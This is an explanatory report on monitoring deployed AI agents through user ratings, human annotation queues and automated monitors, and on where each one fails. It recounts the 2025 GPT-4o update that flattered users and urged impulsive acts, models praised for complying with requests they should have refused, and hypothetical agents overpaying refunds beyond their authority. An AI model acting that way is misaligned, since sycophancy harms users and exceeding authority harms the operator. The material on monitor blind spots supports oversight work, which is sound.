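Each topic provides two numbers, the count of ratings and the count of positive ones, but there are three unknowns: the quality and the two response rates. The shop's 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down fit an agent that is 90% good, with response rates of 1% and 10%. They fit an agent that is 50% good equally well, with response rates of 1.8% and 2%.

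Morandi and Viswanathan supply the missing information by assuming that satisfied users click a rating button about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so, with a wide allowance for error around both figures. With these assumptions, their estimate rose to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the simulation.

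This test favoured the method, because satisfied users in the simulation responded 7% of the time on average, the rate the method assumed. When the researchers made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to respond, the plain average was off by 2.5 points and the corrected estimate by 12.5, so correcting for a bias that isn't there can make the estimate worse.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators set the assumed response rates from their own dashboards, using a shortcut that assumes quality is about 50%. For the shop, this would give response rates of 1.8% and 2%, which would lead back to an estimate near 50%. They argue that the shortcut is safe for any product whose true quality is between 30% and 70%, but the shop's agent is well outside that range. A better way to choose between the two explanations is to have people label a small random sample of sessions.

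Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a deployed system whose ratings showed 34% quality when its true quality was 83%. The example comes from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a defensive publication, which is a disclosure that prevents others from patenting an idea. The two works share an author, and the abstract of the earlier one contains neither figure. Morandi and Viswanathan describe the 83% as "recovered", which suggests that it came from the correction method rather than from people labelling sessions. In their own simulation, the core method from the earlier publication was off by 26 points. They leave confirmation on a labelled live system to future work, so the example is not good evidence of how large the bias is in practice.

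### Using feedback to find faults and to train models

Operators can use feedback to detect problems or to train a model, and errors in the feedback matter more in training. An engineer who reads a trace because of a mistaken complaint loses a few minutes. But when a developer trains a model to produce more of what users praised, usually nobody checks each judgement, and the model can learn any bias that users share.

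In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied remarks that users make to chatbots, such as "that's wrong" or a rephrased request. They call all such remarks implicit feedback because nobody asked for them, although "that's wrong" is explicit in the sense used here. In 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

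To see whether this helps in training, Liu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that users had been unhappy with. It wrote one version from the original request alone and another that also used the user's complaint. The researchers then trained two smaller models on each kind of rewrite. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, using the complaints improved the scores in three of four comparisons and barely changed them in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, using the complaints lowered the scores in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8.

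The requests that drew positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read them and found users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused. Training on that praise would teach the model to comply with such requests.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that feedback looks useless largely because researchers use models to grade the results. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and planted four kinds of error, in one case changing a command to delete inactive users into one to delete all users. A model then tried to repair each answer, with or without simulated feedback that explained the error. Feedback raised the share of successful repairs from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model, and by about 32 percentage points for a small one. Telling the model only that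 a problem existed helped less, by about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

They repeated the experiment with feedback from 1,000 real conversations. The share of complaints resolved rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. For cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, they then asked a strong model judge, which hadn't seen the feedback, to choose the better answer. It chose the repaired answer in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge could declare a tie, which counted as an error.

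The evidence from planted errors is fairly convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. The evidence from real conversations is weaker. There, "resolved" means a second model judged that the new answer addressed the user's complaint. An answer written with the complaint in view has an advantage on that measure, even if the complaint was mistaken. Human annotators agreed closely with the second model on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but only slightly on real conversations (0.24).

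Withholding the complaint from the grader also can't explain all of the earlier results. Liu and colleagues used a model that scores answers to compare rewrites made with and without the complaint. The rewrites made with the complaint won only 19% of the time when the scoring model wasn't given the complaint, which supports Don-Yehiya and colleagues. But they still won only 48% of the time when it was.

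The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed feedback that reflected one user's taste, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan, which eliminated about half of the real cases. The remaining feedback often identified errors that a model judge missed. This is a good reason to have someone read complaints even when model judges are already in use, but it doesn't show that a developer can train on unfiltered feedback. Both studies concern conversations, so neither shows how well feedback reveals an agent's mistaken actions.

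An operator who wants to read complaints made in conversation must first find them. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback. A newer model would probably do better.

A simpler approach is to look for conversations in which the user sent a follow-up message. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 students, who described their purpose and how each conversation had gone. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. By those rates, a reviewer who read only the 120 or so conversations with follow-ups would have found about 36 of the 45 failures. Having fewer conversations to read is useful, although most of those 120 would have been fine. The students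 also chose which conversations to submit, so the rates may not apply to their ordinary use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, shows a risk of using ratings both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. The failure was in what the model wrote, because ChatGPT was serving as a chat assistant and not as an agent that takes actions.

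OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts. During training, the model wrote responses, several reward signals scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

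The offline tests before release generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged the behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Despite their concerns, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

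The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health. Staff monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce this behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

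The A/B test gave OpenAI its first signal from live use, and that signal was wrong. One likely reason is that the test and the training relied on similar evidence. The test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two responses, and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has become more helpful.

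Post-stratification would not have solved this. It corrects for differences between people who rate and people who don't, but the users in the test may really have liked the new model. If so, the result would have been favourable even if they had all rated every response. OpenAI concluded in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

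After the full release, live signals did reveal the problem. OpenAI lists early usage, internal signals and user feedback, but doesn't say which was decisive. In its first statement, OpenAI thanked everyone who had "spoken up", so written complaints probably played a part. Users can describe flattery in a written complaint, but not with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The full release also reached far more people, including more who would object.

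This is good evidence that monitoring caught a failure that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed, but much weaker evidence that only monitoring could have caught it. OpenAI knew about the risk and could have tested for it, and it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process afterwards. Expert testers had also sensed a problem before release, and OpenAI said it would in future let such concerns block a release even when the A/B results looked good. The three-day detection delay would also be longer if counted from the A/B test, where users had already met the same behaviour, but OpenAI doesn't give the dates.

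### Failures that users don't see, or like

Users can at least see a sycophantic reply, but many of an agent's other failures are invisible to them. If the support agent quotes a believable but outdated warranty period, the customer will probably thank it and discover the error a year later, when she is unlikely to change her rating. If it shows her another customer's address, the customer whose address was exposed can't rate the session because they weren't part of it.

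High ratings can coexist with frequent failure. Students in the study by Ojewale and colleagues rated their conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, although 23% of the conversations had failed. One student rated a long exchange 4 out of 5 while noting that about 10% of what the model wrote was inaccurate. Conversations with factual errors averaged 3.57, compared with 2.80 for those in which the model misunderstood the request. The researchers suggest that some students had only partly noticed the errors, though only seven conversations had factual errors. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's rating or comments indicated one, so a conversation counted as a success if the student completely missed its errors and reported no other problem.

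Other failures benefit the user, as the tenfold refunds do. If 100 of the shop's 1,000 bad sessions are overpayments, and customers rate 1% of them, as satisfied customers do, the shop will receive about one rating, and it will be a thumbs-up. If the shop then trains its agent on ratings, it will reward the agent for overpaying.

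## Annotation queues and human review

Customers have little reason to report a refund that is too large, but anyone who opens the trace and compares the refund with the order can see the mistake. An annotation queue sends selected traces to reviewers who can make that comparison, and records their conclusions.

### One trace through a queue

Suppose an agent refunds £400 to a customer who bought a £40 kettle partly with a gift card. Datadog's *Annotation Queues* and Langfuse's *Annotation Queues*, both manuals for commercial products, describe how the trace of that interaction reaches a reviewer and what the reviewer can do with it.

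The shop's software first stores the trace, including the refund call and its result. A selection rule then determines whether anyone will read it. In Datadog, an engineer can write a rule that sends at most 5% of matching traces, such as those that failed an automated check, to a queue. If 40 refunds a day failed the check, about two would reach the queue, and someone would have to add the others by hand. The rule applies only to traces that arrive after the engineer creates it.

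Suppose this trace is one of the two. The queue's owner assigns it to a refunds clerk, who sees the messages and tool calls next to a form containing the rubric. The form has fields for whether the refund was correct, the type of failure (chosen from a list) and an explanation. She marks the refund as incorrect, chooses "wrong amount" and notes that the agent misread the gift-card balance. In Langfuse, she could also write the output the agent should have produced.

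A second reviewer reads the same trace and agrees that the refund was incorrect, but chooses "exceeded authority" as the failure type because the agent is not allowed to pay out more than £100. Datadog highlights the disagreement, and someone with permission to manage the queue compares the two answers and saves a final one. Both reviewers are right here, so it is best to record both failure types.

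The shop can then export the trace to a set of offline tests, but a careless export can lose or reverse the finding. If the shop exports the reviewers' labels instead of the final answer, Datadog keeps only the failure types that every reviewer chose, which in this case would leave an empty list. When reviewers split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the exported value is "true". A tie would therefore mark the refund as correct if the question was "Was the refund correct?" but as a failure if it was "Was the refund wrong?" An engineer can also choose the agent's actual output as the expected answer, and the test would then require a £400 refund.

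A label on a whole trace doesn't record where the mistake happened. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns each run into a nested list of steps for people to label. Both commercial products have structured forms, and Langfuse lets reviewers score individual operations, so the paper's claim that observability platforms offer no structured labelling is too strong. However, many research teams still build their own tools.

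### Approval before an action

A clerk who approves refunds before they are issued can stop a bad one, while a reviewer who reads traces afterwards is too late to do so. But the customer has to wait for the clerk's decision, and the clerk has to check every refund that requires approval, whereas the reviewer can check a sample.

Anthropic's test with planted commands showed that approval also becomes less reliable as requests pile up. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

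Clearer requests would help with some of this. A clerk who sees only "Refund £400 on order 5512?" has no reason to refuse. She probably would refuse if the request also showed that the order cost £40.

### Choosing which traces to read

Since reviewers can read only a small share of traces, the selection rule largely determines what they learn. Random selection gives every trace the same chance, so the failure rate in the sample estimates the rate in all traffic. With triggered selection, reviewers read traces flagged by a signal such as a complaint or an alert, and they usually find more failures per hour. Stratified selection combines the two by dividing traces into groups and sampling randomly from each.

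Suppose the shop has 10,000 traces, of which a monitor has flagged 500. Reviewers read 100 flagged traces and 100 unflagged ones.

| Group | Traces | Read | Failures found | Estimated failures in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 100 | 2 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 42 | 390 |

The raw failure rate is 42/200, or 21%, which overstates the problem because half the sample came from the flagged 5% of traffic. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of 390/10,000, or 3.9%. Almost half of the estimated failures (190 of 390) were never flagged, so a team that read only flagged traces would miss them.

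The figure of 190 is very uncertain because it is based on two failures. The 95% interval for the unflagged failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, or roughly 20 to 670 failures. A simple random sample of 200 traces would have estimated the overall rate with about the same standard error, around 1.4 percentage points, but it would have found only about eight failures for engineers to study, compared with 42. If the shop cared only about the rate, it would do better to read about 30 flagged traces and 170 unflagged ones, which would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points.

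These weights are correct only if the shop knows each trace's chance of selection. *Harness-Bench* (2026), for example, selected 60 runs that had lost marks and 20 that had not for each combination of model and surrounding software, and stored the selection probability with every record. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a company's content-quality checking system, warns that evaluation can become biased if nobody records these probabilities. Reviewers create the same problem when they skip a dull trace for a more interesting one.

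Good triggers can still make review much more productive. In *EviSearch* (2026), two agents extracted data from clinical trial reports, and disagreements between them helped decide which table cells a person should check. The selected cells made up 15.6% of the total but held 40% of the errors, leaving the other 60% in cells that were not selected. Correcting the errors in the selected cells raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for checking the same number of cells at random.

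### Writing the rubric, and rewriting it

If a rubric asks "Was this a good response?", one reviewer may judge the agent's tone and another the refund. Separate questions that reviewers can answer from the trace work better, such as whether the agent opened the right account and whether the amount matched the policy in force that day. Reviewers also need a "can't tell" option so they don't have to guess when a tool result is missing.

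For failed runs, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had annotators mark both the step that caused the failure and the first step where it became visible, and cite the steps that supported each label. The failure's cause and its first visible sign can be far apart. For example, an agent might retrieve last year's refund policy early in a conversation and pay the wrong amount ten steps later. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) adds the rule that annotators looking for the decisive error should ignore mistakes the agent later corrected.

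Reviewers will probably want to change the shop's rubric once they start reading outputs, however carefully the shop wrote it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) named this "criteria drift". Its study had nine practitioners develop automated checks for a model that extracted well-known people and organisations from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, then later decided it was enough if most were. One gave outputs bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Three also found it hard to keep every criterion in mind at once and wanted to grade one at a time, which is another reason for separate questions.

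Nine people working on a simple task for about an hour can't show how often reviewers change their criteria. It is also unclear whether such changes improve the criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that both experts and lay users revised their criteria after reading outputs, but suggested that they may have been reacting to those particular outputs. For example, a reviewer who has spent a week on gift-card refunds may add questions about gift cards and overlook privacy.

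People also judge the same thing differently on different days. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated a research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings were much less stable, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 means perfect consistency. One person's score had to change by about 4.4 points to confidently indicate a real change of opinion. Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence that judgements are noisy than that they drift in one direction. Reviewers who check refunds against a clear rubric should be more consistent, because that task is less subjective than judging a research idea.

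Changing a rubric can make an agent seem to get better or worse. If the shop decides in March that a refund issued a day late counts as a failure, the failure rate will rise even if the agent behaves as before. In Datadog, editing a queue's form leaves existing labels unchanged, so one queue can contain labels made under two definitions. The shop can keep its figures comparable by recording the rubric's version with each label and relabelling a sample of older traces. To see whether reviewers' standards have changed, it can also give them the same few traces every month, much as Zhang and colleagues repeated one idea.

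It also helps to separate the traces used to develop a rubric from those used to test it. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a protocol for labelling traces of retail customer-service agents, used six batches of 32 traces to build and audit its categories and set aside another 20 that nobody opened during this work.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

When two people label the same traces, the share on which they agree can be misleading if failures are rare. Two reviewers who passed every trace without reading it would agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

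κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random while keeping the same overall failure rate.

Suppose two reviewers read 100 traces. Both fail five, both pass 85, and each fails five that the other passes. They agree on 90 traces, so pₒ is 0.90. Each reviewer failed ten traces in total, so by chance both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of traces and both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. That makes pₑ 0.82, and

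κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Between them, the reviewers failed 15 traces but agreed on only five, which the 90% agreement figure doesn't show. If they had both failed the same 45 traces, both passed another 45, and still disagreed on ten, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

Kappa depends on how common failures are, so it should appear alongside raw agreement. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, annotators agreed on 98.6% of one agent's runs and 97.7% of another's, but kappa was slightly lower for the first agent (0.86 versus 0.88).

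Reviewers can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because they may share a mistake. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a Claude model drafted labels for failed coding runs, and two people then reviewed each run and settled the labels. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, but some of that agreement may have come from both reviewers starting with the same draft.

Teams settle disagreements between annotators in different ways. TRAJDEBUG took a majority vote among three annotators, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* had a third person decide, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) had annotators discuss each case. Discussion takes longer, but it is probably the best choice while a rubric is new. If the refunds clerk and her colleague discuss the £400 refund, they will discover that the form should allow two failure types, which they would not have learned from a vote.

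### What reviewers miss

People who search for something rare tend to overlook it when it appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security staff show the same tendency.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images contained one, individual students missed 51.1% of them. Combining seven students' answers by majority vote made the miss rate higher, because a vote reinforces whatever most people do. If each reviewer independently catches a failure with probability p, a majority of three catches it with probability

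3p² − 2p³

With p at 0.489, this comes to about 0.484. The shop would catch more rare failures by rechecking every trace that even one reviewer fails, but it would also spend more time on false alarms.

The researchers then tested remedies in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. One-fifth of the unlabelled images were cancerous. The platform mixed in images with known answers and gave people feedback on them. People missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms when half of the feedback images were cancerous instead of one-fifth.

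Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped. Among people who received the 20% feedback, the average of nine stated probabilities missed far fewer cancerous cells than a majority vote did, even without any correction. The researchers reduced misses further by correcting the probabilities. They used the images with known answers to fit α and β in the formula

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

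which turns a stated probability p into a corrected one, f. They applied it first to each person's answers and then to the average of nine people. With the 20% feedback, the first step alone increased misses, but the second more than made up for this. Before the second step, about 75% of the images with group averages between roughly 29% and 43% were in fact cancerous, so the formula moved those averages upward. In groups that received the 20% feedback, a majority of nine yes-or-no answers missed about 28% of cancerous cells, while the corrected probabilities missed about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of around 3%.

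A team could imitate this by adding traces with known failures to its queue and telling reviewers how they did, but studies of visual search suggest the benefit would be limited. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concluded that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven earlier attempts to reduce missed targets, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these increased false alarms. Inattention may partly explain these results. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people, and feedback may not cure that. These studies all used images, and requiring reviewers to check the refund amount in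 every trace, as part of a rubric, may well reduce the problem.

Reviewers also tend to accept labels that a machine suggests. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 people in which groups of five labeled themes in quotations from community meetings. A majority of the group chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without seeing them, and 81–87% when the form displayed them. People who saw suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster.

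The suggestions also raised GPT-4's measured performance. Its F1 score (which accounts for both missed and mistaken labels, with 1 as perfect) was 0.47 against the unaided labels, but 0.79 when the same GPT-4 labels were compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions. The themes were subjective, so some suggestions may have improved people's answers, and experts might have resisted more of them. Still, this is a serious problem for a team that wants to use human labels to calibrate a model judge. Datadog shows automated evaluation results alongside the trace, so reviewers should ideally record their own answer before they look at the judge's.

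Long traces make reviewing slower and less reliable. Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025) took about 30 minutes to label a trace of an agent answering research questions and 40 minutes for a software repair. Four rounds of checking brought the totals to around 110 and 120 minutes. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer-science students looked for the step that caused each failed run. Pairs of students chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. By contrast, annotators of mobile-phone agents in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a run had succeeded. The tasks differed, but it seems wise to trust a reviewer's judgment of whether a long run succeeded more than their judgment of where it went wrong.

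Reviewers who lack the right knowledge can't see some failures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to check Python code from an agent before handing it on. Some of the code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, and participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have identified most of the bad reviews.

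Beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, but some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results, though practice may have helped as well as feedback.

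Reviewing the support agent's traces takes two kinds of expertise. The refunds clerk knows the returns policy, while an engineer knows that a tool result of "accepted" doesn't mean the money has arrived. If a shop sends every trace to only one of them, it will miss some failures that the other would notice.

### When traces arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose the shop's selection rules send 300 traces a day to reviewers who can read 250. The backlog grows by 50 a day and reaches 500 after ten days, so a trace that arrives then will wait two days. One that arrives after 20 days will wait four. If a trace shows a fault that affects 100 customers a day, a two-day wait exposes about 200 more customers to it.

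A backlog is also slow to clear. If the shop reduces arrivals to 240 traces a day, the backlog shrinks by only ten a day, so clearing 500 takes 50 days. Second reviews use capacity too, and if one trace in five needs a second reader, 250 daily readings cover only about 208 traces.

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the length of the traces. Reading 250 traces at five minutes each takes about 21 hours, or a day's work for three people. At 40 minutes each, it would take 21 people a day. Operators also can't estimate the number of reviewers from a system's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

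When reviewers can't keep up, the shop has to choose which traces to leave unread. Dropping a random part of the backlog doesn't bias the failure-rate estimate if the shop adjusts the weights. Dropping the longest traces would save more time but would bias the estimate, since long runs give an agent more chances to go wrong. Possible overpayments and disclosures should go to the front of the queue regardless. The software's default settings can also determine what goes unread. Datadog limits a queue to 1,000 records and pauses its automatic rules when the queue is full. Those rules don't apply to existing traces, so a failure that arrives during the pause may never reach a reviewer.

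### Who may read a trace

A support trace can contain a customer's address, her purchases and anything else she mentioned. A reviewer needs some of this to judge the agent's work, but the customer may not expect a stranger to read it.

Permission to label a trace is separate from permission to see it. In Datadog, a queue's owner can restrict who may annotate, but other people can still view the queue unless someone also restricts access to the project that contains it. Datadog keeps an annotated trace for at least 90 days after annotation, even if it would otherwise have expired sooner. Deleting the queue doesn't delete the traces, and neither access restriction applies to a spreadsheet that a reviewer has exported to her laptop.

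Redaction software reduces exposure by replacing details such as names, email addresses and card numbers with placeholders, preferably before anyone stores the trace. It is less reliable with free text. For example, a customer has probably identified herself if she writes that she needs the kettle for her husband's funeral in a named village on Friday, even if she doesn't give a name.

Redaction can also remove the evidence of a failure. If the agent sends one customer another's address, and the software replaces every address with the word "address", the reviewer sees a normal reply. Numbered placeholders partly solve this, since "address 2" in a conversation with customer 1 looks suspicious. Assigning the numbers by account rather than by name avoids giving two customers who share a name the same number, which would keep a reviewer from noticing that the agent opened the wrong account.

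Stricter rules can prevent people from checking at all, as when Anthropic's researchers could not compare a model's classifications of user interruptions with the actual conversations. A reasonable compromise is to have most reviewers read redacted traces and let a few authorised staff open the originals, with a record of who opened what and why. Those staff would need to open a random sample as well as the traces that reviewers refer to them, because reviewers can't notice a disclosure that redaction has hidden.

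## Automated monitors and their errors

A monitor can check every trace, whereas people can read only a small share of them. But a mistake in a monitor can affect many more runs than a clerk's misreading of one trace. For example, a rule that misreads gift-card balances misjudges every gift-card order. The main types of monitor, from cheapest to most expensive, are fixed rules, statistical alarms, clustering and model judges.

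### Fixed rules and completion checks

A fixed rule is a few lines of code that compare parts of a trace with each other or with the company's records. The shop could flag any refund to someone else's account, or any that the agent issued before checking that the order was eligible. A completion check tests only whether the agent finished, for example whether it called the refund tool after promising a refund. Such checks take almost no compute, and an engineer can see exactly why one fired.

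Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested rules on a simulated support desk much like the shop's. The agent has to identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility. It then either refunds the authorised amount or passes the case to a person. A script produced 100 correct runs. Mohammadi then created 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, by planting a single fault in a correct run each time.

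Eight rules caught every fault of four types, including refunds without an eligibility check and refunds of the wrong amount. They missed every run in which the agent looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy or made up a promise in its reply, because no rule covered the full sequence of steps or the wording of the reply. They raised no false alarms, but the correct runs came from a script designed to obey all eight rules.

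Stricter rules catch more faults but can flag far too many runs. Mohammadi later added a rule that required the full sequence of steps, and it caught all 50 runs in which the agent hadn't read the policy. When a language model drove the agent instead of the script, the new rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. Some of those runs may have contained real faults, but investigating half its traffic would be impractical for the shop.

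Rules can also reject good work that their writers didn't anticipate. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 runs by agents carrying out tasks on websites. The official rules for those tasks recognised only 56% of the runs that the experts considered successful. A monitor using those rules would have raised an alarm on the other 44%.

### Alarms on rates and drift

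A statistical alarm responds to a change in a number, such as refunds per day or the share of customers whom the agent hands over to staff. Suppose the shop normally issues 400 refunds a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and sets an alarm for any day above 460. If a fault adds 20 wrongful refunds a day, the average rises only to 420, and the daily count would typically take about six weeks to exceed 460 by chance.

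A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, finds small lasting changes sooner by adding up the daily excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which refunds on day t exceed the normal average, and κ is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up in the sum. After the fault begins, z averages 1. With κ at 0.5, the sum grows by about 0.5 a day, so an alarm set at 5 sounds after about ten days. By then the shop has paid about 200 wrongful refunds instead of 800 or more. Without a fault, there would be a false alarm about once every two and a half years. Refunds also rise after Christmas and during sales, so the shop would need to compare each day with similar days.

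An alarm on a rate doesn't identify the runs that triggered it, so someone still has to find them. It also misses faults that leave the rate unchanged. If the agent refunds the usual number of customers but pays some of them ten times too much, only an alarm on the amount paid will sound.

### Planted and natural failures

In August 2026, Dubey applied the same idea within single runs. After each step, software records features such as the agent's text, the tool it called and the time it took. A small statistical model, fitted only to healthy runs, predicts the next step's features, and a CUSUM adds up the prediction errors. The method takes less than a millisecond per step and requires no examples of failure. The study covered 2,823 runs of agents built on three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

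The monitor was best at detecting planted failures when the fault changed the agent's behaviour. Across nine collections of runs with real tools, it caught 17–100% of runs with a chain of tool errors, and 66–86% of goal-drift cases in four of the five collections that included them. It did worse when only the information was wrong, catching at most 20% of runs in which a tool returned the wrong document and 5–50% of runs with a garbled result. It caught every case of corrupted information in the comparison with a model judge, but that result came from a single collection. Adding features that compared tool results with the agent's request raised detection of content faults from 27% to 58%.

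Dubey tested the monitors on natural failures by running agents 30 times without planting any, and 11 runs failed. The agent stopped silently in seven, invented a count in three, and mixed in unsupported information in one. A five-line completion check caught all seven silent stops and raised no false alarms. The behavioural monitors caught only one of the three invented counts and scored failed runs no higher than healthy ones. Even after Dubey recalibrated them for the random setting used in these runs, 36% of healthy runs triggered an alarm. A follow-up study of 55 runs was meant to include at least ten invented results, but only two occurred, so Dubey drew no conclusion about detection.

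Eleven natural failures are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. The monitor also had trouble with any change of model. Dubey used AUROC to measure how well it separated failed runs from healthy ones. AUROC is the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. A monitor calibrated on one model and used on another scored 0.53 and flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, it scored 0.89. An operator that changed its model would therefore need to collect new healthy runs and have someone confirm that they were healthy.

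Checks written for the task did much better than the monitor. Dubey's code recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the tool results and checked that the agent had made every required call. The checks caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. On 120 later runs that were not used to write the checks, they caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. Such checks suit refunds, because code can recalculate the amount, but they can't determine which kettle a customer should buy.

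### Clustering traces

Rules and alarms detect problems that someone has already named. Clustering can reveal others by grouping similar traces for people to read and name. Software turns each trace, or a summary of it, into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and then looks for dense groups. For example, 60 of last week's traces might form a group in which the agent looks up the same order repeatedly and then hands over to staff. A reviewer might read five of them and find that the customer in each had paid with a gift card. An engineer could then write a rule for that fault.

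Clustering tends to group runs by subject instead of by fault. Ten wrong refunds may go unnoticed among thousands of correct ones because the conversations are nearly identical. The shop could improve its chances of finding them by clustering only the runs that ended in a complaint or a handover, but this would exclude failures that led to neither. Many traces may also fit no group. When Morandi and Viswanathan sorted requests by topic, about half fit none.

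Language models can also look for patterns across traces. In *TraceSIR* (2026), one model-driven agent condenses each trace, another diagnoses problems and a third combines the findings from many traces into a report. These reports scored highly in the paper's evaluation, but a well-written report can still leave out a problem. *TraceSIR* also assumes a moderate number of traces and notes that very large collections may need further stages of summary.

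### What a model judge needs to read

Model judges use the most compute because a language model has to read every trace. Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge took about ten seconds per trace on one workstation. At that speed, one machine would need 29 hours to judge the shop's 10,000 daily runs.

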